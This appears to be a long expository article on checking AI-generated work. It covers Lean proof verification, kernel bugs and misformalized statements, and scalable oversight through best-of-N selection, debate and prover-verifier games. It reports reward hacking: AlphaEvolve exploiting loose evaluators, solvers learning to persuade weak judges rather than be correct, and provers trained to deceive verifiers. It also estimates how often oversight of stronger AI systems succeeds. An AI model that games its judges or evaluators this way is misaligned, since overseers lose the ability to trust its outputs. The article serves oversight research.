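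At the 2024 Olympiad, people translated the problems by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six, including one that only five contestants solved. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

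AlphaProof also kept learning during the contest. It generated variations of each problem and trained on the proofs it found until it solved the original. This raises p, and a sound checker ensures that the training never rewards a wrong proof.

Later provers still gain from more attempts, but slowly. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 82.4% of the MiniF2F test problems with 32 attempts each and 88.9% with 8,192. Multiplying the attempts by 256 removed a little over a third of the failures. If the failure rate follows a power law through those two points, halving the remaining failures would take about 4,000 times as many attempts. This estimate is rough, because Brown and colleagues found that coverage on MiniF2F-MATH followed a power law less closely than on their other benchmarks.

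### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof, which was 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's AI model, Claude.

Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, on four grounds:

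- The statement is the one in Mathlib, which experts had vetted. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement of the hypothesis long before the proof existed.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted an exported copy of the proof that no code in the original files could interfere with.

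The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and also confirmed the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that a separately written kernel found no errors in the 1.5 million declarations on which the results depend. A 76,000-line version followed on November 25 and passed his checks too.

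Lean certified the proof well before a readable explanation was available, so mathematicians could know it was correct before they understood why it works. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, dated November 22, still derives the proof's main inequality from unproved hypotheses and refers to the Lean files for some of what it needs.

Neither the communities nor Rubinstein reports how many attempts or how much computation the search took. The proof shows what AI can find and Lean can check, but not how success rises with N.

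### Exact results and estimated positions in games

The rules of Go determine exactly who has won a finished game. A program choosing a move halfway through has to estimate. AlphaZero makes its estimates with a policy network, which gives each legal move a prior probability, and a value network, which predicts the result from a given position. Its Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly follows the move with the highest

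average value so far + c × prior × √(visits to the position) / (1 + visits to the move)

where c is a constant. The second part favors moves that look promising but that the search has rarely tried. At a new position, the search uses the value network's estimate instead of playing the game out. After many rounds, the program usually plays the move with the most visits.

If the value network overrates a kind of position, the search steers towards it, just as search guided by a process reward model fills up with overrated partial solutions. In AlphaProof, such errors only waste time, because the kernel still checks the finished proof. But a Go program has to choose each move before the rules can determine who won.

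In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games with KataGo at superhuman settings, though it did not play Go well by ordinary standards. It led KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded the ring while KataGo still evaluated the group as safe. Human experts learned to win the same way without a computer's help. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but neither that nor training it against the attack removed the weakness.

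### Formal statements that say something else

A correct kernel guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This mistake is fairly harmless because no proof of the statement will compile. A worse mistake is a formal statement that is easier to prove than the intended one, for example because its assumptions contradict one another. The system may then quickly find a valid proof that is a false positive by the intended meaning. Sampling more candidates or checking them with more kernels doesn't help. If 10% of a benchmark's problems have this fault, accuracy by the intended meaning cannot exceed 90%.

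Mismatches are common. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh found discrepancies between the formal and informal versions of more than half the MiniF2F problems. Some were simplifications, so this is not the share of problems with a wrong theorem. Xena reports that, of 290 theorems with accompanying Lean code in the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026, the code for about 38 (13%) did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, and some of the code covered only intermediate results, but a reader could wrongly assume that the accompanying code proved the main theorem.

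A formal statement is harder to check when its terms take more code to define. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. In the proof of the classification of finite simple groups by the company Axiom Math, the essential definitions take about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The author considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is reasonable evidence against errors that would make the statement false, since a false statement should have no proof, but it doesn't rule out errors that make the statement easier to prove.

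A Lean proof of the right statement may still not support the written proof it came from. An AI system translating an argument can repair a gap or take another route, and Lean will accept the result. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up, and that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still establishes its own theorem, but a reader cannot use it to certify each step of the written proof.

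### Added axioms and checker bugs

Lean lets a user write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, or declare a new axiom and build on it. Either could make a hard theorem trivial to prove. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends listing the axioms a theorem depends on and checking that only Lean's three standard ones appear. For proofs by an untrusted author, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed, it recommends a tool called comparator. A trusted person writes the statement in a separate file, and comparator checks that the submission proves exactly that statement with only the permitted axioms.

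The kernel can also have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It exploited a missing check in the kernel that let a proof derive a contradiction. Since every statement follows from a contradiction, the same trick could have "proved" anything. Three days later, Lean's developers received a short demonstration of the bug and pushed a fix within an hour. A week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, had also accepted the proof because of a different bug, which its developers had already fixed.

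Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, questions the value of second checkers and says he knows of no case of one catching an error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs. He adds that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then found more bugs in Lean's kernel, using an AI system specialized in cybersecurity, and that nanoda caught all of them. This is good evidence that a second checker blocks many attacks, although the bugs were found in a deliberate search and not in proofs that people had relied on.

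Ordinary testing reveals little about such bugs because, as *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains, they are rare and tend to occur where the developer never thought to test. A kernel could reject a million ordinary wrong proofs and still accept one that triggers the bug, so the effective f depends on how often the generator produces such a proof. Suppose a generator finds a real proof of a hard theorem once in a million attempts and a proof that triggers the bug once in ten million. On average, one accepted proof in eleven is then invalid. If the statement to be proved is false, every accepted proof is invalid.

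So far this is mostly a theoretical worry. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to. He supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if the set theory behind the proof is consistent. Compiler bugs could still affect it. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean therefore also includes con-ron, a version in another programming language. Both checkers accepted the Riemann proof. Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of Lean checkers, ranks them first for wrongly accepting the fewest invalid proofs.

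### Loopholes in numerical evaluators

Many mathematical searches use a numerical score instead of a proof. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model rewrites programs that search for mathematical objects. An evaluator runs each program and scores the best object the program finds, and the higher-scoring programs become the starting points for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. The system matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several.

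They also measured the cost of searching. On one problem with a fast, clean score, a cheap language model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but its tokens cost 15 to 30 times less. Many runs of the cheapest model beat the published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

Scores are less reliable when the evaluator only approximates a condition. Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere on an interval, but the evaluator tests only 1,000 points. A function that dips below zero between those points passes, and if violating the condition allows a higher score, the search will favor such functions. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit approximations of this kind and unreliable answers from cheap language models used in the setup.

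*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) reports a different loophole. The researchers wanted a measure showing that each step of a procedure simplifies a geometric singularity. Some early candidates relied on a count of objects created so far, which tracks how long the procedure has run rather than whether the singularity has become simpler.

One remedy is to search with the fast evaluator and apply an exact check to the final result. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used this approach to bound how quickly the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size. After the search, the researchers rounded the solution to exact fractions and replaced every logarithm with a fraction that erred on the safe side. A numerical error during the search could waste computing time but not make the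 certified bound wrong.

A formal proof can play the same role. AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions for a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction. Another AI system wrote a proof, and AlphaProof translated it into Lean. In four dimensions the proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so Georgiev and colleagues checked it by hand.

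## Using sampling and search against a weak judge for oversight

Most of the work people want from AI systems has no proof checker. A research plan or a legal argument needs a judge, and as AI systems improve, that judge will more often be less capable than the system being judged. Researchers call supervising these more capable systems "scalable oversight". One simple approach is repeated sampling, in which a person or weak model that could not produce good work alone asks a stronger system for many attempts and selects one.

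### Selecting work the judge could not produce

The main argument for the proposal is that recognizing good work is often easier than producing it. The success formula also includes only the generator's accuracy and the judge's error rates, not the judge's skill at the task, so a judge with a high enough t/f could in principle select work far better than it could produce.

Some early evidence was encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who could chat with an unreliable language model while they worked did substantially better than either the model alone or people working unaided. More recently, *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) drew eight answers to each grade-school mathematics problem in GSM-Plus. A single answer was right 49.1% of the time, and at least one of the eight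 was right 83.6% of the time. Choosing among the eight by comparing them in pairs raised accuracy to 75.5%, about three quarters of the possible gain.

*Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) reports less favorable results from tests on 48 pairs of models. Having the weaker model review the work gave accuracy about 1.5 percentage points lower than using the stronger model's answers. A selector trained on questions with known answers beat the stronger model by 1.2 points, but a rule that needed no known answers, choosing the output with the higher average token probability, fell 3.7 points short of it. Oversight is most needed where there are no known answers to train a selector on.

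### A fixed amount of evidence per check

Each acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by t/f, as derived earlier. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good work and 9% of bad work, so t/f is 10. An accepted candidate is then good about 9% of the time if 1% of all candidates are good, and about 91% of the time if half are. If a second judge with the same error rates and independent mistakes also accepts the candidate, the odds are multiplied by 10 again.

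| Share of candidates that are good | Accepted by one judge | By two independent judges | By three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% good (10 draws) | 50% good (62 draws) | 91% good (125 draws) |
| 10% | 53% good (6 draws) | 92% good (11 draws) | 99% good (14 draws) |
| 50% | 91% good (2 draws) | 99% good (2 draws) | 99.9% good (3 draws) |

The number of draws is how many candidates the system needs, on average, to find one that passes. Drawing more candidates provides no evidence about their quality, but it lets the system require more checks and still find a candidate that passes them all. Each independent check multiplies the odds that a passing candidate is good by the same factor, however many candidates the system draws.

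A ratio of 10 is optimistic for a weak judge. The average language-model judge in Iyengar's MATH-500 data had a ratio of 1.8, and at that ratio it would take eight independent checks to raise the share of good work from 1% to 50%. Judges also tend to make the same mistakes, so a second judge's check usually adds less information than the first.

### When the generator learns what the judge accepts

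The table assumes that f stays fixed. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied what happens when a model trains on a judge's verdicts. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered GSM8K questions, judged its own answers without a reference solution, and then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Zhou measured true accuracy with an answer key that the model never saw.

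Training that rewarded answers the judge accepted raised its acceptance rate from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. In one of the three runs, the judge's false positive rate (f) rose from 0.65 to 0.91. Its true positive rate (t) stayed at about 0.96, so t/f fell from 1.5 to less than 1.1. The share of accepted answers that were right fell from about 28% to about 21%, hardly better than the roughly 20% for unchecked answers. When the same training instead rewarded answers that matched the key, the judge's acceptance rate did not diverge from accuracy, so rewarding the judge's verdicts caused the problem.

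Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. With normal reasoning, the model was right 84% of the time, and after training the judge's acceptance rate exceeded accuracy by only 9 percentage points. This gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. The danger is therefore greatest for tasks at the edge of the generator's ability, which are also the tasks where a developer would most want to draw many samples. The outcome also depends on chance. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, acceptance rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs, but not in the other two.

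Requiring judges from three model families to all agree gave limited protection. Together they still accepted 55% of the trained Qwen model's wrong answers, up from 44%. Training directly against the three-judge panel made the problem worse, and a fourth judge not used in the training accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

The gap also widened without any training. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems and judged them itself. Selecting from 16 programs instead of taking one raised the share that passed the unit tests only from 27% to 29%, while the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and that share grew from 20 to 59 points. The gap can widen without a rise in f because, with 16 tries, the judge accepts at least one program for nearly every problem, whether or not any of the 16 is correct.

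A judge's scores can correlate well with quality overall even if the judge cannot rank the answers to any one prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) points out that this happens when a judge gives high scores on easy prompts and low scores on hard ones. In the paper's example, the best of four responses has a quality of 0.90, but selecting with a judge that gives all four the same top score yields only their average quality, 0.74.

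Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate. This cut f to 0.012, from 0.72 under a prompt that only told the judge to recompute. But the judge could solve 93% of these problems itself. On the programming problems, the same rule helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but slightly harmed a 1.7-billion-parameter one, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Under this rule, a judge that can never solve a problem will reject every correct answer to it, so the remedy is least useful for the judges that oversight by selection is meant to help.

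### One advocate or two

A judge who cannot solve a problem may still learn something from an argument about it. Two experiments from 2024 tested this. Their models are now long out of date, but the experiments are still useful because both applied best-of-N to the arguments.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. In debate, two copies of a model that had read the story argued for different answers. In consultancy, one copy argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. A tool marked which quotations appeared in the story. For every turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments, and a preference model, which also had not read the story, chose the most persuasive one.

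| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

In tests with language-model judges, selecting harder for persuasiveness raised accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy. The error rates explain the fall. If t is how often a consultant with the right answer convinces the judge, and f how often one with the wrong answer does, accuracy in consultancy is

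½ + (t − f)/2

A score of 54% means right answers convinced the judge only 8 points more often than wrong ones. Selection helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones, so this difference shrank. In debate, selection strengthened both sides but helped the side with the right answer more, because the story contained genuine quotations to support that answer. Accuracy fell when the debaters could not use the quotation tool.

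*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions on which the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but it clearly improved on the weak judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments made the debaters more convincing but did not make the judge noticeably more accurate.

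One of their conditions closely resembles oversight by selection. The stronger model argued for the answer it believed, which was right on 84% of the questions without a hidden text, and the judge decided whether to accept it. Judges were about equally convinced by right and wrong choices, so t was close to f and their acceptance was almost no evidence of correctness. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. The wrong choices probably came from harder questions, which would make any judge look worse on them.

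### Later debate experiments

Later work has narrowed the conditions under which an opponent helps. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested code and logic problems in which the judge could see everything. A critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and rebuttals made no difference.

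Human judges may gain more from debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar technologies, using copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters. By design, about half the participants began with a mistaken view of the topic. Reading a debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single advocate was near 50%. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance.

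If a judge is equally accurate whichever of two answers is right, the ratio t/f in the odds calculation is its accuracy divided by its error rate. The 88% that people reached in the story experiment corresponds to a ratio of about 7, and the 57.6% here to about 1.4. Even these ratios overstate how well the judge would do on a hard task, because one of the two answers in each debate was always right, while a batch of candidates for a hard task may contain no right answer.

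*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate during training, where selection pressure is much stronger. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its solutions and stayed fixed throughout training. In one version, the solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favor. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned a reward whenever the judge rejected the solution.

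| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | accuracy fell and verdicts became less reliable |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | accuracy held |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | accuracy held |

The difference in peak accuracy is small, but the stability matters more because a developer who lacks the correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked. With the judge alone, the solver learned to write text aimed at the judge instead of better mathematics, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

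In early debate runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long arguments, which the judge favored. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors fully. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to teach the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also trained a critic separately, using correct answers. It soon learned to recognize wrong solutions but improved slowly at convincing the judge of its verdicts, so a weak judge can fail to benefit from what a good critic knows.

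Theoretical guarantees for debate also depend on what the debaters are trying to achieve. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that if the player who responds to a claim only tries to minimize its worst-case losses, every strategy is equally good, because in the worst case it loses every round. The judge can then make many mistakes. In the same example, the judge makes few mistakes if the players instead minimize regret, which is roughly how much worse they do than the best available strategy.

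### Training solutions to be easy to check

Another way to help a weak judge is to change the solutions it sees. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model (the prover) and a small one (the verifier) on grade-school mathematics. The prover alternated between a "helpful" role, where it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" role, where it was rewarded for convincing but wrong ones. Each round began by training a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the deceptive ones. The experiment is now historical, but it also tested the solutions directly on people.

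Kirchner and colleagues first trained a prover only to reach correct answers. It became accurate, but people with 45 seconds per solution grew slower and less reliable at checking its work. In the game, the helpful prover also became more accurate, and by the end people could check its solutions about as well as before any training. It remained less accurate than the prover trained only for correct answers, and researchers call this loss of accuracy the "legibility tax".

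Verifiers from later rounds were also harder to fool. A separate prover trained only to deceive them needed more training to succeed. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's training compute remained vulnerable for several rounds, while no attack worked after the initial round against those with a hundredth. Later verifiers also chose correct solutions more often in a best-of-N test, but that test gave them equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, as in the bottom row of the odds table. The same verifier would do much worse if only one solution in a hundred were correct.

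The method needs correct answers during training, so using it for work that nobody can grade would depend on clear writing learned on gradable problems carrying over. The legibility tax may be avoidable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the solver unchanged and trains a second model to rewrite the solver's solutions in a checkable form. The rewriting did not reduce accuracy, but the paper leaves tests with human readers to future work.

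### How the gap in ability affects oversight

Several of these experiments compared judges of different strengths. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, went further and estimated how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability, using games between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it. They gave each model a rating for each role, on the Elo scale used in chess. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

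1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A player rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on answers. In most of the games, performance in at least one of the two roles rose roughly linearly with general ability.

They used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general ability, allowing for intermediate steps. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for finding faults deliberately hidden in programs, and 9.4% for a simulated conflict between an AI system and its monitor. The debate figure is barely above the 50% that guessing would give. However, stronger judges in debate were more accurate, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them, which is favorable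 for oversight.

With intermediate steps, a trusted model helps align a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose overseers have a 400-point advantage over opponents of equal general ability, and the target is 800 points stronger than the first overseer. A single step leaves the overseer 400 points behind, with a 9% chance of success. With two steps, each has an even chance and both must succeed, so the overall chance is 25%. With four steps, each has a 76% chance, for 33% overall, but adding more steps lowers the total again. If overseers have no advantage at equal ability, the chance is only about 1%, and extra steps don't help.

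These are extrapolations from games between models that Engels and colleagues instructed to act as adversaries. A sampled answer that is simply mistaken was not written to fool the judge, so ordinary selection may be easier than the games suggest. The analysis of the chain also assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently, but a mistake in aligning one model could weaken every later step.

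### Smaller checks and what they miss

Dividing a judgment into smaller ones could make f much lower. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a version where the judge questions the stronger system over several rounds. If a false claim survives each round with probability q, independently of the others, it survives T rounds with probability q^T. If q is one half, about one false claim in a thousand survives ten rounds. If t = 0.9 and 1% of the work is good, about 90% of the work such a judge accepts could be good.

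Shared blind spots would undo most of this gain. If 5% of false claims rest on something the judge does not understand and so survive every round, f cannot fall below 5%. The same ten rounds then raise the 1% share only to about 15%. The paper found evidence of this problem on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where its model judge's verdicts fell almost to chance. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes a further weakness in human reviewers, who can get even a prescribed check wrong, while the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly.

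Exact checks on part of the work are more dependable. A proof checker can confirm the mathematics in an engineering argument, and tests can confirm that a program runs, which leaves the judge to assess the rest. Suppose exact checks catch every error of the kinds they cover, and these make up 80% of the bad candidates a judge would accept. The checks then cut f to a fifth and raise t/f from 10 to 50. If 1% of candidates are good, 34% of those accepted are good, instead of 9%. Making the same checks more accurate would not help further, because the remaining errors are all of kinds they don't cover. Training a generator against this combination would reward those remaining errors.

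Rare, costly errors are a harder problem. If accepting a bad answer does a thousand times as much harm as accepting a good one does good, accepted answers must be good more than 99.9% of the time to be worth using. Starting from even odds, three independent checks, each with a t/f of 10, only just reach that level. Measuring such a low error rate also takes thousands of known bad answers, which people rarely have for work they cannot evaluate.

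Sampling again after every rejection makes such errors more likely to get through, as with the impossible tasks in the earlier example. If a generator produces only flawed answers to some request and the judge accepts 10% of them, the chance that the judge accepts a flawed answer rises from 10% with one attempt to 88% with 20.

### Accepted answers as training data

Developers often train a model on the answers that a judge has accepted, so one wrong acceptance can affect many later answers. The practice can still work with a weak judge. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes research on whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can surpass the weaker model ("weak-to-strong generalization"). In Kenton and colleagues' related training experiment, the judge could solve only 66.7% of the new problems, but the solver trained with it reached 72.6% even without a critic.

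In a simple model of this process, a generator produces three kinds of answers: 20% are correct, 78% are wrong in ways the judge usually notices, and 2% are wrong but persuasive. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers, 90% of the persuasive wrong ones, and 5% of the rest, and each verdict is independent of earlier ones. After each round, the generator learns to produce the three kinds in the same proportions as in the accepted answers.

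| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepts | False positive rate (f) | t/f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 24% | 7% | 12.6 |
| 1 | 76% | 76% | 32% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 90% | 89% | 81% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 91% | 90% | 89% | 1.0 |

Training on the judge's selections is worthwhile here because it raises accuracy a great deal. But persuasive errors grow from 2% of answers to 9%, and almost no other errors remain. The judge can therefore no longer separate good answers from bad, although its behavior has not changed. Accuracy stops at 91% because correct answers and persuasive errors keep their original ratio of ten to one. The same limit applies to reinforcement learning against a fixed judge. If persuasive errors had been as common as correct answers at the start, accuracy would have stopped at 50%.

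Real training can do better than this by teaching the generator skills that produce new correct answers, or worse by leading it to new persuasive errors, as happened in Zhou's experiment. Researchers disagree about how much wrong verdicts matter. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards, while another 2026 paper calls noisy data "destructive" in its title. Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between random errors and errors the model can learn to reproduce.

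The errors can also pass to the next judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that developers may naturally use one generation of models to judge the next. A model that has learned to treat persuasive errors as correct answers would probably accept them as a judge, and its successor would then start with more of them.

The acceptance rate doesn't show this problem, since in the table it rises with accuracy and then stays high. Zhou's hidden answer key did reveal it, because the judge never used the key and training could not adapt to it. For work without an answer key, the nearest substitute is a small random sample of accepted answers that experts examine at length and keep out of training. Experts could use this sample to estimate the share of persuasive errors, if they can recognize those errors with more time than the judge had.
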